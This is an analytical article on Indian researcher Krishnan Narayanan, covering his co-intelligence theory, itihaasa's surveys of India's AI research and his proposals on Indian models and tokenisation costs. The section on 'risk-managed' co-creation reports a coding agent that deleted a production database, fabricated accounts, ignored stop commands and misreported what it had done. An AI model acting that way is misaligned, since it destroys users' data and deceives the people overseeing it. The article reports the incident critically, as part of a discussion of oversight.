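# Krishnan Narayanan on responsible AI and India's AI ecosystem

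## Who is Krishnan Narayanan, and what does he mean by co-intelligence?

Krishnan Narayanan is an Indian technology researcher and author. He is co-founder and president of itihaasa Research and Digital, a non-profit company in Bengaluru that studies how technologies develop in India, and a doctoral student and researcher at the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras. He writes more about what India does with AI than about AI itself: who does the research, what the government should pay for, and how apps manage the people who work through them. His work rests on a general view he calls co-intelligence, which holds that the main value of AI comes from what people and AI systems create together, not from AI replacing people. He developed it with Venkat Ramaswamy, a marketing professor at the University of Michigan, and much of the theory is Ramaswamy's.

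### Career and institutions

Narayanan has an engineering degree from IIT Madras and a management degree from XLRI, a business school in Jamshedpur. He spent 13 years at Infosys, the Indian software-services company, where, according to itihaasa, he sat on the management council of the research labs and ran a global transformation programme with Microsoft. He also founded a water start-up.

His co-founder N. Dayasindhu described how itihaasa began in an interview for *Alum Ventures*, a newsletter of the business-school alumni association IIMBAA. The two men went to the same school, lived in the same IIT Madras hostel at slightly different times and worked together in the Infosys labs. Around 2014 both went freelance and asked Kris Gopalakrishnan, a co-founder of Infosys, for advice. At his suggestion they studied how Indian IT had evolved and produced an oral history of the industry, with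 about 50 hours of filmed interviews with 56 of its leaders. In 2016 the three of them founded itihaasa to do more work of this kind. Gopalakrishnan is chairman and Dayasindhu is chief executive.

The company's free reports cover digital health, quantum technology, brain research and many other subjects. NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, later cited its 2018 survey of Indian AI research. Dayasindhu describes the method as in-depth interviews with experts in a field, backed by a literature search, and calls the analysis unbiased, which is a little generous. Interviewing insiders is a much better way to learn what they know than to find out where they are wrong. Itihaasa is also close to the industry it studies, since its advisory council consists mostly of founders and former executives of Indian IT companies.

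CeRAI is younger and more technical. "Responsible AI" means research and practice aimed at making AI systems fair, safe, explainable and accountable, and IIT Madras set up the centre to do this work for Indian conditions. A government minister inaugurated it in April 2023, according to IndiaAI, the government's AI portal. Google gave US$1 million as its first "platinum" member, according to IIT Madras (2023). Balaraman Ravindran heads the centre and the institute's Wadhwani School of Data Science and AI. The centre's products include IndiCASA, a set of about 2,500 sentences for testing whether a language model has learned stereotypes about caste, gender, religion, disability or social class.

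Narayanan works on the policy side. His profile page, CeRAI's *Krishnan Narayanan*, lists sixteen publications: newspaper and magazine articles, blog posts, and one report on gig workers. He wrote each of them with Ravindran, Ramaswamy or the policy analyst Omir Kumar. An argument attributed to Narayanan is therefore nearly always a joint one, and it matters who the co-author is.

His two roles overlap in the Co-Intelligence (COIN) Network, which the Wadhwani School and itihaasa established together. IIT Madras (2025) announced it at a conference on AI governance in October 2025 and named Ravindran and Narayanan as its leaders. Its fellows include Ramaswamy and the chess champion Viswanathan Anand, and its interests are grouped into five "futures": the planet, development, work, AI, and learning and governance. Narayanan is thus both a student at the school and its institutional partner,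 and he often writes with its head. The book, the network and the centre's blog are therefore not independent sources, though there is nothing improper in the arrangement. For instance, *COIN #185. Toward Co-DPIs for Co-Innovating Social Change* (Ramaswamy, 2026) reprints a warm tribute to the group's latest book from Jagadish Babu of the EkStep Foundation, who is also a fellow of the network.

### Co-intelligence and automation

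The idea builds on earlier management writing. In 2004 Ramaswamy and C. K. Prahalad argued that companies and customers "co-create" value in their dealings with each other, rather than companies making it alone and handing it over. *The Co-Intelligence Revolution* (Ramaswamy and Narayanan, 2025) applies this argument to AI. The 440-page book gives more than a hundred examples, from L'Oréal's skin-care advice to Siemens's factories.

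Co-intelligence means that a person and a machine work together to reach a result neither would have reached alone, whereas automation means that the machine takes over the person's task. In an extract published by Scroll.in, the authors ask companies to see AI as "augmenting, and not just automating, human work". This wording leaves plenty of room for automation, but the authors reject the assumption that AI must lead to it. They rely on the economist Daron Acemoglu, who holds that the present emphasis on automation is a choice, and that tax policy and research priorities could produce a kind of AI that supports employment. Their argument depends heavily on those incentives, because a firm that can get the same output for less without an employee has no commercial reason to keep that employee.

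Ramaswamy's later post gives a more usable test, since one can check who makes the decisions in any workplace. He writes that in a co-intelligent system, humans "interpret, validate, and decide", while AI "augments, surfaces, and connects".

It is unclear whether this arrangement will last. In *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence*, Ethan Mollick (2026) recalled that his 2024 bestseller, *Co-Intelligence*, was about a world of chatbots, in which people cooperated with AI by prompting back and forth. An AI agent that completes a whole job from an instruction leaves less for the human partner to do. Ramaswamy and Narayanan can reply that they are recommending a way to design work, not describing how people used chatbots in 2024. That reply seems right, but it means the arrangement will last only if the incentives support it.

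### The PIEX lens

The book's main tool is the PIEX lens, a way for managers to look at what their organisation does. It predates the book and did not start out as a theory of AI. Ramaswamy and Pieters (2021) wrote of "Platformized Impact Ecosystems of Engagements of Experiences" in *How companies can learn to operate as co-creational, adaptive, "living" enterprises*. In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared, itihaasa's report *Digital India Innovation and the Experience-verse Revolution* shortened this to Platforms, Impacts, Engagements and eXperiences, with examples from the metaverse, which was then in fashion. The lens directs attention to platforms of interactive engagements that drive impacts in ecosystems of life experiences. That description is hard to follow at first, but Narayanan and Ramaswamy (2022) make it clearer in *Becoming a Co-Creative Living Enterprise in the X-Verse*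 with the case of a hospital.

- *Platforms* are the digital systems through which people and organisations deal with one another. A hospital that once relied on its own building and equipment now also reaches patients at home, through a telehealth service.
- *Engagements* are the separate moments of dealing. A patient with a pacemaker feels uneasy and wants to consult the usual doctor remotely, or has a crisis while out of town.
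- *Experiences* are what those moments are like for the person living through them, and for the family, who are relieved to know that urgent care is within reach. The authors locate value here, and not in the sale of a consultation.
- *Ecosystems* are all the parties who must act for the moment to go well: hospital, laboratory, insurer, home-care service.
- *Impacts* are what changes as a result. Hospitals count patients and revenue. The authors would have them look also at physical and mental wellbeing and, for a whole country, at the gaps in health coverage.

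The advice to start from the person, find everyone that person depends on, and judge the outcome by wellbeing is sensible, if not surprising. It helps a manager decide where to look, but it doesn't explain what AI can or cannot do. Some of the claims that surround it are also impossible to test. The 2022 report calls the universe of these experiences the "X-verse" and asserts that all enterprises operate in it "even if they don't realize it", which no observation could disprove.

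The lens is more useful when applied to a real case such as Jugalbandi, a chatbot that helps people in rural India find out about government welfare schemes and is named after a duet between musicians. According to AI4India's *AI for India, By India*, which introduced a podcast with both authors, Jugalbandi combines WhatsApp, which people already have on their phones; Bhashini, the Indian government's translation service; and ChatGPT, which runs on a foundation model, a large AI model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Bhashini is part of what Indians call digital public infrastructure (DPI), shared digital systems on which both government and business can build services. The best-known examples are Aadhaar, for identity, and UPI, for payments. During the pandemic, UPI let vegetable sellers take money by QR code.

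A villager sends a question in her own language. The translation service and the model turn it into a query, find the relevant scheme and send back an answer she can understand, whatever language the official document was written in. *Harnessing creative energies of human intelligence and AI* (sudhirendar, 2025), a favourable review of the book, puts the number of government programmes concerned at 20,000. Through the lens, WhatsApp, Bhashini and ChatGPT are the platforms, the question and answer are the engagement, and the experience is learning what she is entitled to without having to find an official who speaks her language. The impact is whether the pension or the scholarship arrives. By the authors' own standard, this is what should be measured, and a count of programmes does not measure it.

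The case also shows how much the line between augmentation and automation depends on the person affected. Jugalbandi adds to what the villager can do, but it automates the work of a clerk or middleman who used to explain the schemes.

### What "risk-managed" requires

The authors almost always describe co-creation as "risk-managed". Narayanan's longest explanation of the phrase is a two-page article written with Ravindran, "Responsible AI: Risk-Managed Co-Creation for a Co-Intelligent Future". It appeared in the *Market Scan Report* (2025), a newsletter from Infosys, Narayanan's former employer.

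They begin with an accident in July 2025, when a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live production database, fabricated user accounts, ignored commands to stop and gave a false account of what it had done. They conclude that such agents need tighter access controls and that a human must approve their actions. They use other examples to illustrate further requirements. Adobe trained its image generator Firefly only on licensed and legally approved content. Air Canada was held responsible for its chatbot's mistaken promise of a refund, although it had tried to blame the AI. They say developers should audit medical models for bias as well as accuracy. CeRAI researchers have studied language models in emergency triage and opioid prescribing. They also say farmers should check AI-generated crop advice against what they see in their own fields.

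Developers often use one AI model to evaluate the output of another. Ravindran and Narayanan object that the leading models are becoming alike, both in their internal representations and in how they reason about harm and fairness, so the evaluating model may share the blind spots of the model it tests. They conclude that human oversight remains critical. Their premise is good, but it shows only that a similar model makes a poor evaluator. People have blind spots too, and a person who approves hundreds of outputs a day is not much of a safeguard. A bias audit, which compares a model's recommendations for different groups of patients, looks like a more reliable remedy than human oversight.

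All this is practical, and a company could act on most of it right away. But the article sets no level of risk at which a project should not go ahead, and it names nobody with the power to halt one. The word "managed" suggests that the project will proceed.

The Infosys article's list of risks is also selective. It includes bias, misinformation, copyright, unreliable agents and unequal access, but omits job losses, the market power of AI companies, the energy their systems consume, and the deliberate use of AI for cyberattacks or weapons. It also omits the possibility that people might lose control of systems more capable than Replit's. The same issue of the newsletter summarises Bench-2-CoP, a study that found a similar imbalance in nearly 195,000 questions from AI benchmarks. More than four-fifths of the questions concerned hallucination or bias, and almost none covered evasion of human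 oversight or loss of control. In 2024 Ravindran and Narayanan had published a newspaper piece under the headline "AI safety isn't just about preventing a 'rogue AI'". That headline does not rule out rogue AI as a concern, but their article a year later does not discuss it.

### Reception of the book

The book's harshest critic so far has been Prabir Purkayastha, a writer and activist in New Delhi. Purkayastha (2026) called it "by and large a wasted opportunity" in *Unlocking New Frontiers of Value*. He had hoped for an account of what machine intelligence is and how it differs from human intelligence. Instead, he found "a torrent of words" that the authors never properly explain, and he compared the authors to Humpty Dumpty, who makes words mean whatever he chooses.

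He is right about the vocabulary. The extract in Scroll.in describes managers "leveraging tokens of digital intelligence (TDIs) through a risk-managed PIEX lens", and what the abbreviations stand for changes. A year later, in Ramaswamy's post, TDI stands for "Tokenized Dynamic Intelligences". COIN began as a short form of co-intelligence, but the publisher's description of the sequel by Ramaswamy, Ozcan and Narayanan (2026), *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, expands it as "co-creatively generated intelligence".

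Purkayastha also complains that Ramaswamy and Narayanan describe AI products much as a sales team would, and another published extract supports this complaint. In it, they celebrate Microsoft's Bing Copilot for its 5 billion chats and 5 billion images within a year, and quote Microsoft's chief executive on having made Google "dance". They also call Bing the "browser of choice" for ChatGPT, though Bing is a search engine. In their defence, they were not writing the kind of book he wanted. Talks at Google (2025), introducing their appearance there, described it as "a practical guide for leaders", and they call their examples "thinking props", conceding that the cases illustrate the thesis but do not prove it.

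His case against the technology is weaker. He writes that large language models are "stochastic parrots", trained on text alone, which mimic language without understanding it and will not lead to general intelligence. By mid-2025, before the review appeared, leading models also worked with images, so the text-only premise was already out of date. Co-intelligence also depends little on whether he is right. Ramaswamy and Narayanan call AI "a different kind of intelligence", and a translation service can be useful to a villager whether or not it understands her.

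Purkayastha's remaining charge is that they ignore who owns the technology, which he says is a few global monopolies interested only in profit. They do consider commercial motives. The 2022 itihaasa report warned that technology seemed "to come ahead of humanity" in business, and the book asks companies to balance shareholders' profits against the good of society. But appealing to each firm's conscience does not answer Purkayastha's worry about the power of a few. Jugalbandi shows the difficulty, because two of its three parts, ChatGPT and WhatsApp, belong to American companies, and a villager who uses it to access her government's schemes depends on the terms those companies set.

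## What did itihaasa find when it mapped India's AI research?

Whether India could build a system like Jugalbandi from its own parts depends on who does AI research there and what they have to work with. Itihaasa Research and Digital examined this in *Landscape of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning Research in India* (2018). Its staff interviewed 25 researchers and analysed figures for 2013 to 2017 from Scimago, a public database that ranks countries by their scientific papers. Gopalakrishnan signed the foreword. The rest has no named author, but Narayanan and Dayasindhu are the contacts for queries, and they summarised the report in *Artificial Intelligence Research in India* for the magazine Geography and You.

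### A small field

itihaasa found that India's AI research field was old but very small. IIT Kanpur taught what was probably India's first AI course in the late 1960s, after H. N. Mahabala returned from a year at MIT. Between 1986 and 1995, a government programme on "knowledge-based" computing produced about fifteen PhDs. Indian interest in AI for public services is much older than chatbots. One early program, Eklavya, helped community health workers deal with sick toddlers.

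According to itihaasa's estimate, India had 50 to 75 principal investigators in AI (researchers who lead their own projects) by 2018. About 100 people a year were finishing AI doctorates, compared with 2,000 in China. The doctorate figures are rough and given without a published source. One interviewee thought the computer science departments of the top 20 engineering universities had 500 to 600 PhD students in total. If a doctorate takes about five years, those departments would produce about 100 PhDs a year across all of computer science, and the number in AI alone may well have been lower.

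The older IITs each had clusters of 70 to 100 GPUs, the processors researchers use to train most AI models, while Canada's national AI infrastructure had more than 3,000. One researcher estimated that a laboratory needed 50 to 60 GPUs, so each of these IITs had enough for only one or two laboratories.

### Papers and citations

India looks much stronger in the publication data. Itihaasa Research and Digital ranked it third in the world in number of AI papers and fifth in citations, although the published table covers only eight countries and omits others such as Germany. The last column below, which is not in the original, shows citations per paper.

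| Country | Papers, 2013–2017 | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2,497 | 12,081 | 4.8 |
| Canada | 5,293 | 19,186 | 3.6 |
| United Kingdom | 9,958 | 34,836 | 3.5 |
| China | 37,918 | 117,927 | 3.1 |
| United States | 32,421 | 92,612 | 2.9 |
| France | 6,815 | 16,781 | 2.5 |
| India | 12,135 | 18,700 | 1.5 |
| Japan | 10,653 | 13,863 | 1.3 |

Itihaasa wrote that India compared favourably with France, Japan and Singapore in both papers and citations. That is true of the totals, but India beat only Japan on citations per paper. The average French paper drew 1.6 times as many citations as the average Indian one, and the average Singaporean paper more than three times as many.

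Some of the wording is also misleading. Itihaasa described American papers as "cited 5 times more often" than Indian ones, but five is the ratio of the two countries' total citations, and the United States published 2.7 times as many papers. The average American paper drew a little less than twice as many citations as the average Indian one. Itihaasa also understated Canada's lead, describing Canadian papers as cited "slightly more" when on average they drew more than twice as many citations as Indian papers.

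Citations per paper is a crude measure. New papers have had little time to collect citations, so a country whose output is growing fast looks worse than it is, and an average can hide a few excellent groups. But a survey of AI talent that itihaasa quoted also found India behind, with 44 papers at the top AI conferences, where the field publishes much of its best work, compared with 206 from China and 3,017 from the United States.

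If 50 to 75 principal investigators had written all 12,135 papers, each would have published between 32 and 49 a year for five years, which hardly anyone does. Most of the papers must have come from people outside itihaasa's estimate, at other universities, colleges and companies. The interviews therefore describe a small elite that wrote only a minority of the papers in the publication table.

### Five obstacles and six recommendations

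The interviewees named five obstacles: too few good research students, too little computing power, administrative bottlenecks, poor data and isolated research groups. Most of itihaasa's six recommendations address one of these.

Itihaasa found that many good master's students did not want a doctorate, and those who did preferred to do one abroad, so they took what they had learned about a project with them when they left. It recommended fellowships for PhD students and postdocs, summer schools for undergraduates, and a fund to bring professors to India for at least three years, reasoning that students follow faculty.

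For computing, it recommended a national facility with many GPUs, along with funding to design processors in India. One researcher estimated that a machine with eight of the cheapest GPUs would cost about ₹1.8 million, and a whole laboratory between ₹10.8 million and ₹14.4 million (roughly US$150,000 to US$200,000 at the time), which is equivalent to the cost of six to eight such machines.

Equipping a laboratory for each of the 50 to 75 principal investigators would have cost at most about ₹1.1 billion, less than half of what a government task force had already proposed to spend each year on a national AI mission. But this estimate covers only the machines, and one interviewee complained that the air conditioning in university computer rooms kept failing.

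The third recommendation was to focus on Indian data sets, tools and problems. A vision system for driverless cars that is about 80% effective in Western conditions might be only 40% effective on Indian roads, itihaasa wrote. Speech recognition has to handle Hindi and English mixed in one sentence, and interviewees suggested using film and television scripts as training material. They wanted researchers to pledge to share their data for free, and a law requiring AI companies to open up their training data so that others could look for bias.

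Interviewees said that it was rare for more than a couple of professors at one institution to work on the same problem, and that Indian researchers were theorists, not "builders". Itihaasa proposed multidisciplinary centres of excellence, each with one or two "grand challenges". It modelled these challenges on the driverless-car races that DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran between 2004 and 2007. People from the winning teams later helped start Google's self-driving car project.

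The sixth recommendation, closer links with start-ups, addresses the complaint that Indian research seldom becomes a product, rather than any of the five obstacles. About 40% of the interviewees were already working with start-ups or had one growing out of their laboratory.

itihaasa made no separate recommendation on administration, but suggested that the new centres could give travel grants. According to one interviewee, a professor could spend ₹300,000 on international travel over three years and a student ₹100,000 over five. Researchers had to apply for government travel money months ahead, although conference trips come up at shorter notice.

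### Did AI researchers need more money?

Given all this, itihaasa's statement that AI researchers in Indian universities "seem to receive adequate funding support" is odd. Its evidence was that over 90% of the academics it interviewed had received grants or consulting work from private industry, which shows that companies had paid them but not that the funding was adequate. Just before that passage, itihaasa wrote that better funding would ease the shortage of computing.

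The most likely explanation is that the money was tied to short projects. Companies preferred projects lasting six months to a year, while academics wanted several years. A company with a one-year contract may pay for the project, but it has little reason to buy the university a shared computing cluster or pay to cool it.

In the foreword, Gopalakrishnan called for India to raise its research spending from 0.8% of GDP to 3%, with half coming from government and half from private sources. Government spending would have to rise from 0.6% to 1.5% of GDP, a 2.5-fold increase, and private spending from 0.2% to 1.5%, a 7.5-fold increase. He compared India with the United States at 2.7% and with China and South Korea at 4%, though China's own figure was only a little over 2%.

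The interviews do not support the 3% target, and they were not designed to. The target covers all of science, and AI researchers were better placed than many others. In itihaasa's parallel study of neuroscience, only about a quarter of researchers had worked with industry. The target may be right for Indian science as a whole, but the AI researchers made much more specific requests, and some of these, such as simpler travel rules, would have cost almost nothing.

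### What 25 interviews can show

Fifteen of the interviewees were academics and ten worked in industry or independently. The academics make up 20% to 30% of the estimated number of principal investigators, which is a good sample of so small a group, so they are probably right when they agree that their laboratories need more students and GPUs.

The percentages are less reliable than they look, since "more than 90%" of fifteen academics means fourteen or fifteen people. All fifteen worked at the IITs, the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bengaluru, or two well-regarded institutes of information technology in Hyderabad and Delhi. Itihaasa asked these professors about the students who leave India, but did not ask the students themselves.

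The interviewees also had an interest in the answers, since people who run laboratories rarely say they need less support. Two of them were professors at IIT Madras, including Ravindran, who later became Narayanan's co-author. Two of the projects that itihaasa praised as examples, the Shakti processor and the Robert Bosch Centre for Data Science and AI, also belong to IIT Madras, and all three of itihaasa's founders have degrees from there. Both projects may well deserve the praise, but someone without ties to IIT Madras would have been a better judge.

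The interviews are weakest on subjects outside the laboratory, such as employment, because expertise in AI does not make someone an expert in labour economics. Most of the researchers believed that AI would not cause large-scale job losses. One view itihaasa recorded was that displacement might seriously affect "only one generation of humans", which is not very reassuring. NITI Aayog's *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025) was more pessimistic. It listed a high risk of job displacement in the technology sector, gaps in computer science education and a shortage of AI talent, but concluded that the number of technology jobs could still grow if India acted strategically.

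### India's position since 2018

The government has since approved the IndiaAI Mission, its programme for AI computing, data, models, skills and safety, with a budget that Carnegie Endowment (2025) put at about ₹104 billion. India still produces many papers overall but few at the best conferences.

*Mapping India's AI ecosystem* (Cavaglioni, 2026) described a high volume of papers between 2023 and 2025 and named SRM Institute of Science and Technology, Chitkara University and Vellore Institute of Technology among the key research organisations. None of itihaasa's interviewees came from these private universities, which supports the suspicion that its interviews missed the places that produce much of the country's output.

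India has a small presence at the top AI conferences. Outlook Business' *India Ranks 14th in the World, Below USA, China in AI Research* reported a study of ten leading conferences from 2018 to 2023 by Change Engine, an organisation that supports AI start-ups. India contributed 1.4% of the papers, compared with 30.4% from the United States and 22.8% from China. The talent survey that itihaasa quoted in 2018 had placed India thirteenth, so its rank had barely changed, although the two studies may not have counted the same conferences.

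India was not catching up either. According to The Wire, Change Engine found that India's conference papers grew by 15.5% a year between 2014 and 2023, while those of comparison countries grew by 20% to 30%. Change Engine thought India would need growth of at least 40% a year to reach a 5% share in five years. That estimate looks optimistic, because even with 40% growth India's share would only reach about 3% if everyone else's output grew by 20% a year.

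China has increased its output of AI research while remaining widely cited. It accounted for 23.2% of the world's AI publications and 20.6% of the citations, according to The Next Web's (2026) report on Stanford University's annual AI Index.

Indian researchers are also still leaving, and India sends more of them abroad than any other country, according to ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety*, which draws on the same index. However, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. Indian policy did not cause this drop, but the fund for returning professors that itihaasa proposed in 2018 would probably attract more applicants today.

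### The later reports

In *The AI & Data Science Workforce* (2022), a joint study with the Indo-U.S. Science and Technology Forum, itihaasa returned to the shortage of trained people. Dayasindhu and Narayanan signed it with Nandini Kannan, the forum's executive director. Their survey received 113 responses from 105 universities and colleges.

Their main finding was that AI courses were spreading quickly but many departments lacked the means to teach them well. Of the respondents, 62% already offered programmes in AI or data science, but only 29% estimated that more than half of their faculty had expertise in either. The most serious problems were a lack of good data sets and computing, which fits the 2018 interviews. The shortage of research students, which had topped the earlier list, ranked much lower in this one, perhaps because most of these institutions teach more than they research.

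At least a quarter of departments offered no ethics course in their bachelor's programmes. The authors insisted that every undergraduate programme needs one, covering privacy, fairness and explainability. This part of the survey is the closest to Narayanan's later work at CeRAI. The authors also warned that some of their conclusions might not generalise. The forum had sent the questionnaire to its own grantees and to local chapters of a computing society and an online-learning programme, so the 62% is probably too high for Indian colleges as a whole.

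The January 2025 "report", *Driving Deep-Tech Startups in India*, is a four-page opinion article by Gopalakrishnan alone. Gopalakrishnan (2025) argued that companies built on long scientific research need patient investors, closer ties with universities and public support. He repeated his call for research spending of 3% of GDP, half of it from private sources. He also wanted such start-ups to pay no income tax for ten years and a reduced rate for the next seven. Grants would help more in the early years, because these start-ups, by his own account, take many years to develop a product, and an income tax exemption doesn't help a company without profits.

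His examples are connected to his own roles. He praised a government programme, crediting it with over 1,500 new technologies and products from more than 650 companies, and disclosed that he chairs it. He also praised Axilor Labs and one of the start-ups it produced, but didn't mention that he is chairman of Axilor Ventures.

Dayasindhu had earlier been more sceptical about the label "deep tech". Krishnan and Dayasindhu (2022), in *Deeptech Time find common definition build capabilities*, complained that what Indians call deep tech is "mostly copycat applications of digital technologies". (The first author is Rishikesha Krishnan, director of the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore.) Gopalakrishnan's definition does require extensive research, but a government that offers generous tax breaks will need some way to tell deep tech from copycat applications.

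The most recent report, *The Architectural Imperative* (2026), is about hardware. Itihaasa Research and Digital produced it with the Centre for Nano Science and Engineering at IISc. It has no individual author on the cover, though Narayanan is again a contact. Its main conclusion is that chips made with memristors could greatly reduce the energy AI uses, and that India should fund their development.

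In an ordinary computer, data travels between the memory and the processor, and itihaasa wrote that this can take up to a thousand times more energy than the calculation. A memristor is a component whose resistance depends on the charge that has passed through it, so it can store a number and calculate with it in the same place. Engineers arrange memristors in a grid and set the conductance of each, *G*, to one of the weights of a neural network. They apply the input as voltages, *V*, along the rows. Each memristor passes a current *I* = *GV*, the currents in each column add up, and the totals are the product of the input and the weights. The grid does this multiplication, which makes up most of a neural network's computation, in a single step.

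The physics is sound, and the IISc group's device, which can hold 16,500 distinct levels of conductance, is impressive. Itihaasa's case for the technology is less careful. It repeated a projection that computing could use all the energy the world generates by 2040. That projection is better read as proof that the trend cannot continue than as a forecast. Itihaasa also said memristor systems can be up to 220 times as energy-efficient as high-end GPUs on some tasks, but the paper it cited is from 2018, so the comparison is with processors that are now at least eight years old.

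The method had also narrowed since 2018. The only experts quoted at length are Sreetosh Goswami and Navakanta Bhat, who lead the memristor work at IISc. Gopalakrishnan, who wrote the foreword, disclosed that he is a trustee of the Pratiksha Trust, which funds one of the centre's projects. Goswami was more cautious than the surrounding text. He admitted that after 17 years no memristor product comprehensively outperforms a CPU or GPU, and he blamed the unpredictable materials that most groups use. Bhat expected to have a single chip running YOLO, a model that recognises objects in images, by the end of 2026. That would test the technology on a practical task and allow its energy use to be compared with a current GPU's.

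## What does he think India should build, fund and regulate?

Narayanan wants India to build its own foundation models for a few sensitive fields and use foreign ones for most other purposes. In the meantime it should make small, specialised models, while public money pays for shared data and fundamental research. He argues this most fully in *AI models for India*, a guest column written with Ravindran for Shaastra, IIT Madras's science magazine. The column is undated, but CeRAI lists it under 2025. *AI models for India* mentions a January 2025 government announcement and calls the IndiaAI Mission's request for model proposals "recent", so they probably wrote it in the first half of that year.

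### From adapting models to building them

Two years earlier, Narayanan had been less ambitious. In March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, Gopalakrishnan, Narayanan and Dayasindhu (2023) wrote in *Understanding Generative AI* that training a model from scratch cost too much for the vast majority of companies. They advised companies to fine-tune an existing model instead, which means training it a little further on their own data.

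They thought translation and coding would matter most to India. For translation, they described an early pilot of the WhatsApp chatbot for government schemes and repeated a story from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. A farmer asked about a government programme, and the bot told him which website to use. He said he wouldn't go to any website and wanted the bot to do it for him, which it did. On coding, they expected AI to make programmers more productive "but not replace them entirely". That prediction still allows for many job losses in India, where so many people work in software services.

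In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model comparable to OpenAI's, and Ravindran and Narayanan responded with a column in the Indian Express. According to Vision IAS's *After DeepSeek* (2025), a summary for civil-service candidates, they called for "mission-mode" projects (government programmes with a fixed goal and a dedicated team) to develop Indian foundation models, with money from government, companies and philanthropists. The idea looks affordable partly because the summary's figure of $6 million for DeepSeek's final training run leaves out the years of work that came before. Ravindran later told Jacob (2025), in *India Needs to Think About Its LeapFrog Moment in AI Research*, that the Chinese government had deliberately started investing over a decade earlier.

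### Large models, small models and research

In their Shaastra column, Ravindran and Narayanan call for Indian foundation models in national security, healthcare and governance. The main obstacle is data. DeepSeek needed more than a trillion tokens (the units of text a language model processes) to train its base model, and Indian data would also need checking and cleaning. So they recommend starting with small models for narrow tasks. Developers could still begin with a larger global model and fine-tune it, or connect it to a company's own documents so it looks up the relevant passage before answering.

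This gives India only partial independence. Unlike Jugalbandi, a hospital that runs an open model on its own computers doesn't depend on an American company's terms. But it still inherits whatever the developer trained into the model. The Indian government's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser warns that biases in a foreign foundation model can spread to every application built on it.

Ravindran and Narayanan admit that small models, though cheaper and faster, are often worse at understanding and reasoning than large ones. Shaastra's *When small is big* (2025) gives the example of CAMB.AI, a start-up whose speech and translation models have only 80 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and take up about 300 megabytes on a phone. Pushpak Bhattacharyya of IIT Bombay favours models limited to one domain, one task and one language, such as answering farmers'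 questions in Kannada. He hopes that many such models could pass questions to each other. Together they would cover more subjects, but a question that requires considering soil, weather and debt together would still need one model that can do so.

The concession is awkward for the rest of the plan, because poor reasoning does the most harm in fields like health and security. A small model may be good enough for booking appointments in Kannada but dangerous for diagnosis. A hospital might have to choose between a weaker Indian model and a stronger foreign one, and the column doesn't explain how to decide.

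In the column, Ravindran and Narayanan also ask the government to fund research into better model architectures, cheaper training and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Part of their case, that the latest models struggle with truly novel questions, is out of date. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six newly written problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and in 2026 AI systems proved mathematical results that had long been open.

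They also wrote that models can fail unpredictably on unfamiliar data, and this has held up better. Even a capable AI agent can go badly wrong without warning, as Replit's did in July 2025. So the case for testing models before a ministry relies on them is as good as it was in 2025. Settling for a model that reasons less well now means giving up more, since the best ones can do so much more.

### Tokenisation and the price of Tamil

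In the column, Ravindran and Narayanan conclude that Indian languages need their own rules for tokenisation, the splitting of text into units called tokens. "The cat sat on the mat" divides neatly into six words, but a Tamil noun changes its ending according to its role: *puttakam* is "book" as a subject, *puttakattai* is "book" as an object, and *puttakattin* means "of the book". A token for "book" alone doesn't show which role the noun has. In Hindi, *khel rahā hai* ("is playing") spreads a single verb over three words, and Ravindran and Narayanan worry that a tokeniser will separate *khel* from the words that mark the action as continuing.

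The grammar is right, but the examples don't show that a model loses the meaning. The tokeniser keeps the Tamil ending in the next token, and the model processes the two tokens together, much as it processes "is" and "playing" together in English. A more certain effect of bad splitting is that the text takes more tokens, and AI companies charge by the token.

The worst cases come from the way developers build tokenisers. Shravan (2026) explains in *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* that most tokenisers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, and repeatedly merge the pairs that occur most often in a training sample. An English letter takes one byte, while a character in the main Indian scripts takes three. If the sample contains hardly any Odia, the tokeniser never merges Odia bytes, and every character becomes three tokens. One tokeniser from the French company Mistral has no Odia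 entries and needs about 18 tokens for an average Odia word.

Shravan also counted tokens per word for GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model with essentially the same tokeniser as GPT-4o. English needed 1.22, Hindi 1.64 and Tamil 3.15. With Meta's Llama 3.1, Tamil needed 12.28. But words are not a fair unit for comparing prices, for the reasons Ravindran and Narayanan give. Tamil uses one word where English uses several, and Hindi often uses several where English uses one.

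Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, avoided this problem by using 2,009 sentences that professionals had translated into each language. They divided the number of tokens in one language by the number in English:

*P* = (tokens for all the sentences in the language) ÷ (tokens for the same sentences in English)

On GPT-4o's tokeniser, *P* is 1.98 for Tamil, compared with the 2.6 one would expect from the word counts, and 1.57 for Hindi, compared with 1.3. At a fixed price per token, *P* is also the ratio of the costs. Arimbur and his co-authors estimated the bill for a hypothetical customer-service bot that handles 100,000 chats a month, each of which would take 800 input tokens and 400 output tokens in English.

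| Language | *P*, GPT-4 | *P*, GPT-4o | *P*, Sarvam 105B | Monthly cost, GPT-4o | Monthly cost, Sarvam 105B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | ₹56,600 | ₹3,600 |
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 | ₹89,100 | ₹4,700 |
| Tamil | 7.63 | 1.98 | 1.47 | ₹112,000 | ₹5,300 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 | ₹283,600 | ₹5,100 |

A Tamil service on GPT-4o would cost almost twice as much as an English one, and the model could process only about half as much text at once. Ravindran and Narayanan were therefore right that tokenisation affects cost, but the choice of supplier affects it much more. A model from Sarvam AI, an Indian start-up, would handle the Tamil chats for less than a tenth of what the English ones would cost on GPT-4o. These figures don't measure the quality of the answers.

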